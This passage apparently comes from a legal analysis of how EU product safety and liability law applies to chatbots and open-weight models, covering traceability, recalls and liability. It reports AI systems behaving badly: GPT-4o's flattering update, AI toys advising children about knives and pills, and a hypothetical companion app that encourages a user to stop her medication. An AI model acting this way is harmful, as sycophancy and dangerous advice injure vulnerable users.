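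Suppose a developer in Singapore sells a companion app through an app store, and the app encourages a user in Austria to stop taking prescribed medicine. If the listing clearly shows the developer's name, the store can argue that no average consumer would have thought the app was the store's own. That argument is weaker if the store promotes the app as part of its "family assistant" range, puts only its own name on the receipt and mentions the developer in small print. The user can then ask the store to name a liable business in the EU, and if there is none, the store may have to pay.

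Article 8(4) gives stores a practical reason to collect the details that the GPSR requires. The responsible person on a listing will often be an importer or authorised representative, either of whom can be liable under the PLD. A store that has the name on file can therefore answer the request in a day.

This rule poses little risk to most model hubs, because the uploader's name usually appears at the top of a model's page. Companies that run custom chatbots on their own models face a greater risk of liability, but they face it as manufacturers, whose liability does not depend on any of these conditions. The consumer organisation BEUC considers marketplaces' responsibilities unclear and, in *EU must step up its efforts* (2026), calls for an overhaul of the market surveillance rules.

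### The 2026 sweep of marketplaces

More than 1,200 marketplaces had registered with the Safety Gate Portal by the end of 2025 (European Commission, 2026). The best evidence on how well marketplaces follow the rest of Article 22 comes from coordinated checks, or "sweeps", by national authorities.

In 2026 the authorities examined nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces (The Brussels Times, *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short*, 2026). They checked whether the platforms had registered and named their contact points and whether each listing contained the required information, but did not test whether the products were safe.

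| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplaces registered, with a contact point for authorities | 53% | 91% |
| Marketplaces with a contact point for consumers | 64% | 100% |

Only 58% of the listings in 2026 gave the manufacturer's details, the responsible person and the product identification. The other 700 or so lacked at least one of these. Authorities sent the marketplaces 560 orders about non-compliant listings.

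Part of the rise in registrations could come from a change in the sample. The 2025 sweep covered only childcare products on 47 marketplaces, about 25 of which had registered. If the authorities had only dropped twelve unregistered marketplaces, the registered share would have risen to 25 out of 35, or 71%. Reaching 91% would still have required other marketplaces to register, unless the authorities also added new ones that already had.

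The Consumer Safety Network's *Summary results of the first product safety sweep* reports that 52% of listings gave the manufacturer's full details in 2025. The share was 65% on very large platforms and 24% on smaller ones. The 2026 figure of 58% covers three kinds of information together, so it is not strictly comparable with the 52%.

Registration and contact point duties apply whatever a platform sells, so the sweep gives some reason to expect that an app store which accepts that it is a marketplace will have met them. It provides no direct evidence about software listings. App stores review apps before publication and could refuse those with missing details, which might produce better results than shopping sites get. But two in five listings were incomplete even for goods like cots, which everyone agrees are products with a manufacturer, whereas sellers of chatbots can doubt whether the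 rules apply to them at all. Smaller platforms did poorly in 2025, which suggests that specialised model marketplaces may too, although that result also concerns physical goods.

### The DeepSeek app

Authorities have already tried to have a Chinese AI app removed from European app stores, though not under product safety law. On 27 June 2025, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported DeepSeek's chatbot app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the DSA. The Commissioner objected that the app sent users' conversations, uploaded files and location data to China without the safeguards required by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

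DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU. On 6 May the Commissioner had asked the company to stop the transfers, make them lawful or withdraw the app from the German stores, and it did none of these. The Commissioner then turned to Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland, which are both established in the EU.

Both stores refused to block the app, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. The Commissioner planned to challenge the refusals through the stores' internal complaint procedures and, if that failed, possibly through out-of-court dispute settlement. The report still describes the notice as a pragmatic way to deal with serious breaches.

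Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* is more critical. It asks whether app stores should become "quasi-judicial arbiters" of complicated data protection disputes, and warns that an app might be illegal in one member state and acceptable in another. This objection is strong for data transfers, where a store would have to judge foreign law. It would be weaker for a documented safety problem, such as an app that tells children how to hide an eating disorder, because a store can check that by using the app.

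Apple and Google could decline the Commissioner's notice because a notice, even from a public authority, leaves the decision to the host. An order from a product safety authority under Article 22 of the GPSR is binding, and the marketplace must comply within two working days. But the authority can issue one only against a dangerous product, and sending conversations to China does not by itself endanger anyone's health or safety. The stores might also have argued that they are not marketplaces when an app is free.

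The notice concerned only DeepSeek's apps and had no effect on its downloadable weights. The company went on publishing new models on Hugging Face that summer. The legal objection does not apply to the weights, because a person who runs them on a laptop sends nothing to DeepSeek. A firm in Munich could also avoid the transfer by building a chatbot on the same model and hosting it in Germany.

*USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a US Department of Homeland Security order bars civilian federal agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove third-party products developed with DeepSeek's technology. The order binds the agencies as customers and does not require any hub to take the weights down.

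If the problem were a safety defect, removing the app would solve less of it than it would have in the Berlin case. If the model itself recommended dangerous doses of a medicine, the weights on the hub and other companies' apps built on them would probably have the same defect. An authority would have to approach each platform separately. If a hub is not a marketplace, the authority could send it a notice, which the hub may reject, or show a serious risk and use its last-resort power to have content removed.

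## Can a released model be traced, corrected or recalled?

Suppose a Finnish authority finds that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses of a painkiller, and that the fault lies in open weights which other companies also use. The authority has to find the other products that contain these weights and get somebody to correct them. It could trace faulty kettles through batch numbers and invoices, but the records for AI models are much poorer. Whether anyone can correct a model also depends on who holds its weights. A company can quickly change a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies that other people have made.

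### The records the law requires

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) requires businesses to label their products and keep records about them. None of these duties mentions AI models, but each has a plausible equivalent for them.

| Label or record | Kept for | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| A type, batch or serial number, or another identifier | No period stated | A version name in the app's settings or in a text file inside the download |
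| The manufacturer's name, postal address and electronic address | No period stated | The same settings page or text file |
| Technical documentation | Ten years from placing on the market | The risk analysis and safety tests for that version |
| Which businesses supplied the product, its components or its embedded software, and which businesses received the product | Six years from the supply | The hub account, file name and download date, or the API contract |
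| Known risks, complaints, accidents and corrective measures | Ten years from the supply | Reports of dangerous answers, and the filters or retraining that followed |

The technical documentation does not have to include the weights. But test results are worth little if nobody can repeat the tests on the same version, and a copy of a small model fits on a memory stick. A careful manufacturer would therefore keep one. (A firm that becomes a manufacturer by modifying a model needs documentation of its own.)

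The supply records have a gap, because a business only has to name other "economic operators". The hobbyist in the volunteer case is not one, because they supply nothing commercially. Read literally, the rule does not require a firm that builds an app on the hobbyist's variant to record where the variant came from, although the firm can hardly analyse the app's risks without knowing.

Suppliers must also be able to identify their business customers, so a developer with GPSR duties would have to be able to name the businesses that downloaded its model. A hub that allows anonymous downloads can give the developer a download count but no names. The developer could solve this by making business users log in, but few people who publish open weights would welcome that.

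On a literal reading of Article 2(1), the AI Act's disclosure duty would displace the part of the GPSR that contains all the duties in the table. The rules on recall notices and remedies are in a different chapter, which the European Commission's GPSR guidelines list among those that still apply. A chatbot company might then have to tell customers which version it is recalling, even though it never had to label the versions. The guidelines also exempt products placed on the market before 13 December 2024 from the new labelling rules. If the unit placed on the market is the version rather than each copy, a model uploaded in the summer of 2024 never needs a GPSR identifier, even in copies that people download today.

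Article 18 allows the Commission to set up a traceability system for product categories that are likely to present a serious risk, and to specify which data businesses must collect about the products and their components. For companion apps, such a system could require businesses to record the underlying model and the models it was derived from. The Commission would first need evidence of serious risk, such as accident reports.

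### Names, hashes, model cards and bills of materials

A version name is easy to read and to search for. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the full names of models on Hugging Face. They found Python files containing such names in 194,674 projects, 86% of which loaded a model. An authority could use the same method to find open-source apps built on a dangerous model, but not to search the private code of commercial apps. A name also proves little by itself, because anyone can give the same name to a different file.

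A hash, a code calculated from a file's contents, is much harder to fake. SHA-256, for example, produces a code of 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code. A hash can therefore prove that two files are identical, but not that they are similar.

This makes the hash useless for recognising modified models. Suppose one of the billions of weights in the original file is 0.7312. Compression might round it to 0.75. Fine-tuning might move it to 0.7309. Merging, which combines two models into one, might average it with the other model's 0.5312 to give 0.6312. All three new models could still recommend the dangerous dose, but none of their hashes would match the original's. Even converting the file to another format changes the hash, although every weight stays the same. The exception is fine-tuning that produces a separate add-on file, because it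 leaves the original file and its hash unchanged.

A model card is the page where an uploader describes a model. It can list the parent model, the training data and known weaknesses, but its accuracy depends on the uploader.

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up a list that covers at least the top-level components, but they will not have to publish it. Standards bodies have extended the main formats to cover AI models and training data. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* that package managers record the components of ordinary software automatically, whereas model hubs rely on what uploaders type in.

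| Identifier | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Version name | Which version the supplier says it is | Anyone can reuse or change it |
| Hash | That a file is an exact copy | Any change to the file breaks the match |
| Model card | Parent, purpose and known risks | The uploader may leave things out |
| Bill of materials | Every listed component | Only as complete as the information behind it |

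The best label would combine several of these. If each derivative recorded its own hash and its parent's, an authority could trace a family of models from file to file even though every file has a different hash. This would take uploaders almost no effort, but the GPSR does not require it.

### How much of a model's ancestry is on record?

Most of what researchers know about model families comes from tags that uploaders add themselves. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and links models to the parents named in their tags. The tags also show how a model was made from its parents, such as by fine-tuning, compression or merging. One of the resulting family trees starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and has 147 members in five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen direct descendants, only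 two of which have descendants of their own.

If Granite had a safety defect, an authority could use these tags to quickly find 146 more models to check. It would miss every derivative whose uploader had not named the parent. Jewitt and colleagues counted the tags on 1.92 million models in August 2025 and found that only 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named training data. Developers trained some of the other models from scratch, so those have no parent to name. Many uploads are also unimportant, since only 7.7% of the models had a "like" from another user. The share of important models missing a parent record is therefore probably below 70%, but nobody knows the figure.

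Ajibode and colleagues studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the fields for the licence and the method of reuse were empty, including those of some frequently downloaded models. They trained a classifier to fill the gaps using each model's tags and its configuration file, which the most common software needs to load the model. Derived models often lack general settings that their parents had and contain new ones for a particular task or type of compression. Filling the gaps raised the number of family chains with a traceable method of reuse from 31,795 to 131,788. The additional labels are predictions, so an authority can use them to decide where to look but not to prove how a model was made.

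Long chains of modification are common enough to matter. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

Information also changes or disappears along the chain. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the child had a different licence in 15% of them, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include its terms. When a Gemma derivative had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains those terms.

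A wrong licence label can mislead a firm about its own legal role. If a developer's licence excludes use in the EU, the Commission treats an EU firm that builds on the model anyway as the model's provider under the AI Act. A firm that downloads a derivative labelled "MIT" may never learn of the exclusion.

Documentation also gets thinner as models are adapted. Laufer and colleagues found a model card for 67% of all models, and for almost all of those with known relatives. A derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contained wording that indicated automatic generation. A fine-tune can introduce new risks, so it needs a better description than this. Jewitt and colleagues found that where a model came with a complete licence and copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it had kept the notice.

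In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40% of model producers and 45% of users named undocumented base models as one of the most serious barriers to tracing. The other main complaint, from 54% of producers and 42% of users, was that information is scattered across several platforms.

### Can a test reveal which model a product contains?

An authority that has no records, or does not believe them, can test the product itself. Related models tend to make the same unusual mistakes, and *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a test based on this tendency. The test uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong and that an unrelated model rarely gets wrong in the same way. It puts these questions to the suspect model, with the options in several different orders, and counts the matching answers. In one example, a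 descendant of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B matched the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while a model from Alibaba's next generation, which counts as unrelated, matched it on 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs, the new method detected 87.8% of the related pairs. Four older methods detected between 7% and 19%. Much of this difference arose because the older methods did badly when the two models received their questions in different formats. When the formats matched, the best older method detected 82% and the new method detected 90%.

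A false alarm rate of 1% can still produce many wrong accusations. Suppose an authority tests 1,000 chatbots, of which 50 contain the dangerous model. It would find about 44 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others, so nearly one in five flagged chatbots would not contain the model. If only 10 of the 1,000 contained it, more than half of the flagged chatbots would be false alarms. The 1% is also a rough figure, since it corresponds to only about seven unrelated pairs in the experiment.

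*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing a model that may have several ancestors. The method compares the suspect model's answers with those of many candidate models. If the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, the method adds it to a list of probable ancestors and tests the rest again. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the list contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 entries on average. The researchers used only models with up to three billion weights, and an authority would need to have the right ancestors among its candidates.

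Both results depend on knowing which models are really related. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that there is no independent way to establish this, so researchers mostly rely on uploaders' statements. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin. A company that knew the question set could train its model to answer differently.

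Zhang and colleagues advise against using their test as the only basis for enforcement. At an earlier stage, a match could still give an authority good reason to demand the company's supply records, and the company would then have to explain where its model came from.

### Correcting a hosted model

A dangerous model is easiest to correct if it runs on its developer's servers. One example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

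According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the update on Friday 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within about four days of the full release, all users had the old model back without having to do anything.

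The episode also shows the limits of this kind of correction, since a rollback cannot undo the conversations people had before it. OpenAI's automated tests and a small user trial had given good results, but none of its pre-release tests measured flattery. Although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", the company released it. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

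OpenAI wrote that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance. If an update like this made a chatbot a dangerous product under the GPSR, the manufacturer would have to inform consumers and notify the authorities even if it restored the old version. It would notify the authorities through the Safety Business Gateway, the EU's online reporting system for businesses.

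Firms that build on an API may not receive corrections automatically. A reseller that uses a fixed, dated version to avoid unexpected changes keeps that version's defects until it switches. It should therefore follow the developer's safety notices and be able to change versions quickly.

### Cutting off a customer

A developer can also stop supplying a customer whose product is dangerous. In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund reported on Kumma, an AI teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. When the bear ran on GPT-4o, it explained sexual fetishes to testers. When it ran on a model from the French company Mistral, it told them where to find knives and pills and how to light matches.

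OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its toys. The suspension either ended quickly or had little effect. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that FoloToy resumed sales after what the company called a week of rigorous review. Its customer portal then offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models, although neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access.

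Other reports point to different models. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* cites FoloToy's website, which named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Futurism's *Model Behavior* suggests FoloToy might be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, and reports that OpenAI would not clarify whether it was. So journalists and consumer researchers could not establish which model was inside a well-known toy.

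The bear did become safer. In December, PIRG found that it no longer explained fetishes or how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. But the suspension alone could not have made it safer, because some of the dangerous answers had come from a different supplier's model. A toy maker that loses one model can connect another within days or run open weights itself, so the threat of losing access works best against a firm that depends on one supplier.

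Suppliers also have to notice misuse before they can act. Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, but Futurism reports that PIRG found at least five AI toys online that claimed to use Google's Gemini models. An EU authority investigating such a toy could demand supply chain details that would show which model it contains, but parents have no comparable right.

### What remains for copied weights

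Under the GPSR, a withdrawal prevents a product in the supply chain from reaching more people, while a recall seeks "the return of a product" that consumers already have. Returning a file makes no sense, because the sender keeps a copy. The AI Act's definition of recall, which applies to AI systems, fits software better because it includes disabling a system or taking it out of service.

The GPSR can still work for downloads if courts do not insist on a physical return. Its rules on remedies already allow an operator to tell consumers in a recall notice to dispose of a product themselves if this is easy and safe, as deleting a file is. To recall a local model, the operator would then ask people to delete the old version and offer them a corrected one.

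| Measure | Whom it protects | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the file from the hub | People who have not yet downloaded it | Anyone with a copy, and users of re-uploads and derivatives |
| Publishing a corrected version | New users and those who choose to switch | Anyone who keeps the old file |
| Writing to people who downloaded it | Those who gave contact details | Anonymous users, and people who got their copy elsewhere |
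| Publishing a warning | Those who see it and know which model they use | Users of apps that do not name their model |
| Ordering businesses to correct their products | Every user of a product that the business hosts | Users of products that the authority has not found |

The last measure in the table is often the most effective. A firm that downloads weights and runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace the model for all its users at once, as OpenAI did. No one else can replace the copies on people's private computers and phones. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them. When people use an open-weight model through an app, the difficulty is finding the app, which is why records of each model's ancestry matter so much.

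Under Article 35 of the GPSR, the business must notify all affected consumers it can identify, using any customer data it has. If it cannot reach everyone, it must also publish the warning as widely as possible. The Dutch firm in the fine-tuning case could easily notify its subscribers, because it has their addresses and can display a message in the app. A developer whose files anyone can download without an account would not know whom to notify.

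Such a developer could ask for an email address before each download. If it used the addresses for anything other than safety warnings, the free release would become a commercial supply under the Product Liability Directive (PLD).

A written recall notice must carry the headline "Product safety recall" and describe the product, the danger and what consumers should do. It must not play down the danger with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". For a model, it should give the version name and the hash so that users can check whether a file is an exact copy of the recalled one. A different hash would not show that a compressed or fine-tuned variant was safe.

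The business responsible for the recall must normally let consumers choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. Subscribers to a companion app could choose between a corrected version and their money back, though the GPSR does not specify how many months' fees a refund would cover. For a free model, the refund may be zero, which leaves the corrected version as the only useful remedy. Consumers may have to install it themselves if they can do so easily and safely. (Whether a manufacturer that supplies no update must compensate people for the resulting harm is a question for the PLD.)

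These limits also apply to the Commission's power to have general-purpose models recalled under the AI Act. A provider that hosts its model can switch it off for everybody in the EU. If the weights are public, a recall could achieve little more than removing the official file, warning users and pursuing the businesses that still offer the model.

### Enforcement so far

It is unclear whether any EU authority has used product safety law against a chatbot or a model. The best-known European measure against a chatbot, the Berlin notice about DeepSeek's app, relied on data protection law, and the Commission's 2026 requests to model providers were based on the AI Act.

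Most of the publicised safety cases concern toys, and much of the pressure has come from outside government. In late November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children. Amazon then removed toys from at least eight brands (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). It said that brands selling AI toys needed prior approval and had to meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay, the advocacy group that announced the removals, complained that Amazon had missed a few toys. AI companions for adults remained on sale.

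Amazon's delisting resembles a withdrawal, but it was the retailer's own decision. Delisting a toy does nothing for families who have already bought one. A recall under the GPSR would entitle them to a remedy, and to a direct warning if the seller had their details.

The UK government, Amazon and eBay were investigating a talking toy rabbit for toddlers that had given sexualised answers (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*). It was one of at least 28 chatbot toys on sale in the UK without evidence of safety testing. Three weeks later, 52 MPs and peers called for such toys to be taken off sale until they were shown to be safe (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*).

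Toys should be the easiest AI products to police because they have a box, a brand and usually an importer, and EU law has regulated them for decades. A chatbot on a website gives authorities none of these starting points, so enforcement against software will probably depend even more on outside testers. Under the GPSR, these testers, like anyone else, can report a dangerous product through the Safety Gate Portal, and the Commission must pass verified reports to the member states concerned where appropriate. Qualified consumer organisations can also bring representative actions in court against businesses whose breaches of the GPSR harm consumers collectively.

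## Who pays when a distributed model causes harm?

Suppose a self-employed translator in Cologne subscribes to the companion app that the Dutch firm from the fine-tuning case launched in 2027. She has a history of depression, which medication has kept under control. Over five months, the app agrees with her that the tablets dull her mind and that her friends don't understand her. She stops taking the tablets, becomes severely depressed and spends seven weeks in hospital. An authority could make the firm correct the app, but that would not replace the income she lost. To get compensation, she would have to sue under the German law that implements the EU's Product Liability Directive (PLD).

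### A loss of €90,000

The translator's own losses come to €90,000:

- €55,000 in lost income
- €10,000 for therapy that her insurance does not cover
- €25,000 for pain and suffering

Article 6 of the EU's directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", and a psychiatrist's diagnosis of severe depression should meet that test. She can then claim all material losses resulting from the illness, including lost income. If the app had only given her bad business advice, the same €55,000 would be a pure economic loss, which the directive does not cover.

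Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law, so the third item could be larger or smaller in another member state. Her health insurer can claim the hospital costs it paid, because the directive also allows claims by those who take over an injured person's rights.

Claims have no minimum or maximum amount. The old rules made people bear the first €500 of property damage themselves, but Januschewsky notes that this deduction now disappears. Germany also used to cap a manufacturer's total liability for personal injury. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill, removes the cap because the directive does not allow one.

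The rules limit claims for data more than claims for objects. If an AI agent ruined a laptop that the translator used for both work and private purposes, she could claim for it, but she could not claim if the agent deleted a folder she used for both, because the directive excludes data with any professional use. For private data, the German bill lets the injured person demand the cost of restoring the data instead of having to let the manufacturer try to restore it.

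### Was the app defective?

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires, regardless of what this particular user expected. A court also considers the needs of the group for whom the product is intended, which for a companion app includes lonely people. It considers foreseeable misuse too, so the firm could not defend itself simply by saying that nobody should take medical advice from a companion app.

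Under recital 31, information supplied with a product cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A line under the chat window saying that the app can make mistakes would therefore give the firm little protection. However, the app is not defective merely because the firm or a competitor later released a safer one.

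The greatest threat to the translator's claim is the argument that the app only gave her information. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, the Berlin law professor Wagner (2026) applies the *Krone* judgment about the newspaper's horseradish tip to chatbots. Wagner concludes that even grossly wrong medical advice from a chatbot falls outside product liability, including when it damages someone's health.

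Wagner accepts that one basis of *Krone*, the distinction between products and services, is now doubtful because the new directive covers some services. Wagner instead bases the conclusion on recital 13, which excludes information, and on fundamental rights. Courts often have to weigh freedom of information against a person's reputation or privacy, and Wagner argues that the concept of a defect is unsuited to this.

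That is a good reason to keep defamation out of product liability. It is less convincing for an app that persuades a depressed person to stop taking her medication, because the directive expressly protects health and the app isn't merely passing on a columnist's opinion. But if a court agreed with Wagner, the translator would lose under the PLD however good her evidence was, and would have to prove negligence under ordinary German law.

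### Getting evidence from the company

The translator has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. She has her conversations and medical records, but the firm has nearly everything else. Article 9 of the PLD therefore lets her ask the court to order disclosure once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. She might ask for:

- the system prompt and every change the firm made to it
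- the conversations on which the firm fine-tuned the model
- the risk analysis and the test results for the version she used
- complaints from other users about medication

The firm may have to create new documents, such as a table of all those complaints. The court can also require the firm to present technical evidence in an understandable form. The firm can in turn ask for evidence it needs for its defence, which could include the translator's medical history.

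The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It can restrict who sees a document or attends a hearing, but the firm cannot withhold evidence merely because it is secret.

Under Article 9, the translator can obtain evidence only from a business she is suing, and only what that business has at its disposal. The Dutch firm cannot hand over the Chinese developer's safety tests if it never received them, so she would have to sue the developer as well. The German bill also allows disclosure only once she has filed a lawsuit, so she has to decide whether to risk the cost of suing before seeing the firm's tests.

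The German government expects disclosure to cost companies a total of about €26,000 a year. It assumes about 10,000 product liability cases a year in Germany, a disclosure request in a tenth of them, and 40 minutes of work per request at €38.60 an hour. Forty minutes may be enough to find the drawings of a simple product such as a kettle, but restoring an old version of a chatbot, with its prompt and filters, and searching its complaint records could take an engineer days.

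### When the court presumes a defect

Article 10 of the PLD helps claimants who cannot fully prove their case. A court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

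The presumption about disclosure could apply even to a developer in China that ignores the court, but the translator would still have to collect any damages.

The presumption about safety rules links the PLD to the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR). If the Dutch firm never analysed the app's effects on mental health, the translator can argue that the firm broke a rule meant to protect people like her. But she loses this argument if the AI Act's disclosure duty displaces the manufacturer's duties under the GPSR, as a literal reading of Article 2(1) implies.

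Wagner points out a contradiction in the directive. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires, but under Article 10, breaking a safety rule only creates a presumption of a defect, which the firm can rebut. One way to reconcile the articles is to apply Article 7 to rules on how safe a product must be, and Article 10 to rules on tests, records and documents. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point, and the German bill copies both rules unchanged.

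The directive gives an exploding glass bottle as its example of an obvious malfunction. A chatbot that suddenly recommends taking a hundred tablets might also qualify, but one that agrees slightly too readily with its user over five months probably would not.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. Showing this will be difficult at first, because courts are supposed to rely mainly on similar cases and there are hardly any.

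Article 10(4) is the most useful rule for claims about AI. It applies if the claimant, despite disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, especially because of technical complexity. The claimant then only has to show that whatever she cannot prove is likely. Under Recital 48, machine learning is an example of complex technology, and a claimant does not have to explain an AI system's characteristics or how they make proof harder.

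The Dutch firm will probably argue that the translator's depression would have returned anyway. If the court accepts that proof is excessively difficult, she only has to show that the app's defect was a likely cause, for example with a psychiatrist's opinion and messages in which she discusses stopping the tablets. The firm can still rebut the presumption, perhaps by proving that she stopped taking them before she installed the app.

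### The order of defendants

Article 8 of the PLD lists the businesses that can be liable. Some are liable at the same time, while others are liable only if nobody higher on the list is available in the EU.

| Defendant | When it is liable | In the translator's case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the product | The product is defective | The Dutch firm |
| Manufacturer of a component | Its component was defective, made the product defective and was integrated within the product manufacturer's control | The Chinese developer, if it released the weights commercially |
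| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer of the product or component is outside the EU | Usually no importer; a representative only if the developer appointed one |
| Fulfilment service provider | The manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there | Probably none for a download |
| Distributor | Nobody above can be identified in the EU, and the distributor fails to name such a business or its own supplier within a month of the injured person's request | Not liable, because the Dutch firm is known |
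| Online platform | As for a distributor, and the platform also seemed to be the supplier | Not liable, for the same reason |

The translator can sue the Dutch firm, the Chinese developer and the developer's representative together. She does not have to try the manufacturer first.

The PLD's definition of a representative seems to include one that a model developer appoints under Article 54 of the AI Act, because the definition does not limit the tasks that the mandate covers and recital 37 refers to tasks under EU legislation generally. A small agency in Lisbon that agreed to keep documents and answer letters from the AI Office could therefore be liable without fault for the whole €90,000.

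Such an agency would need insurance or a promise from the developer to cover its losses, and either would make representation more expensive. But an injured person would gain a defendant in the EU. Because the AI Act exempts many open-source models from the duty to appoint a representative, an injured person is most likely to lack that defendant when the developer publishes the model's weights.

The one-month rule matters more for the IT company in Lyon that sells a US developer's chatbot under the developer's name. If the company is the importer, an injured customer can sue it immediately. If it is only a distributor, the customer first asks it to name a liable business in the EU. The US developer does not qualify because it is not established in the EU. If the developer has no importer or representative there, the Lyon company has no liable business to name and becomes liable itself after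 a month.

### Who is liable for a volunteer's mistake?

Under recital 15 of the PLD, a business that builds a volunteer's free open-source software into its product can be liable for defects in that software, but the volunteer cannot.

Suppose the Dutch firm had built its app on the hobbyist's variant from the volunteer case, and the hobbyist's training data had made the model disparage psychiatric medication. The firm would owe the translator €90,000 and could recover nothing from the hobbyist under the directive, since Article 14 allows recourse only against other liable businesses. The German bill includes this rule in § 4, so German courts would not have to rely on a recital.

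If the dangerous tendency came from the Chinese developer's original weights, the hobbyist's involvement would not necessarily protect the developer. The weights would still be a component of the app, although the developer could argue that it had supplied a different model from the one the firm used. The firm would need to test both models to show where the defect began.

This allocation is reasonable because the firm earns money from the app and chose the model, but it leaves a gap when no business is involved. If the translator had downloaded the hobbyist's file and run it on her own computer, neither the hobbyist nor any firm would owe her compensation under the directive for the hobbyist's mistake.

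### Defences and their limits

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not place the product on the market. This defence protects hobbyists, as well as companies if someone took the product against their will. A developer whose unpublished weights were stolen and posted online could use it for harm that the stolen copies cause.

A manufacturer is also not liable if the law required the feature that made the product defective. This defence is unlikely to help a company whose chatbot discourages people from taking their medicine, since no law requires a chatbot to do that.

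The development risk defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company knew. The Dutch firm could hardly claim in 2027 that nobody knew fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, because researchers had published experiments on this by 2024. It would have a better argument if the defect were a new kind of failure that no test had yet revealed.

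Member states may restrict this defence. Germany's bill keeps it, except for products containing genetically modified organisms. Wagner supports keeping it and reports that no manufacturer is known to have used it successfully in a German case in forty years.

A manufacturer can also argue that the defect arose after release, but Article 11(2) rules this out if the defect comes from software, a related service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. The same applies to a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". The Dutch firm runs the companion app on its own servers and can change it at any time. If the app became dangerous only after an update in its third month, the firm would still be liable.

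The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied a necessary safety update and did not may have to pay for the resulting harm. It is not liable for harm caused by the user's failure to install an update it supplied. A court may also reduce the compensation if the user was negligent. For example, if it found the translator 20% responsible because she had ignored her doctor's calls, she would receive €72,000. The fault of a third party, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness in the app, does not reduce what she receives.

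### Does an open-weight developer keep control?

Under Article 4(5)(b) of the PLD, a manufacturer has control if it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades". A developer can therefore still have control after releasing its weights, even though it cannot change the copies on other people's computers.

The Chinese developer can upload a corrected model to the hub at any time. An injured person would argue that this is an ability to supply an update, just as a company supplies security patches by offering them on its website, even if some customers never install them. Recital 51 supports this reading because it distinguishes supplying an update from installing it.

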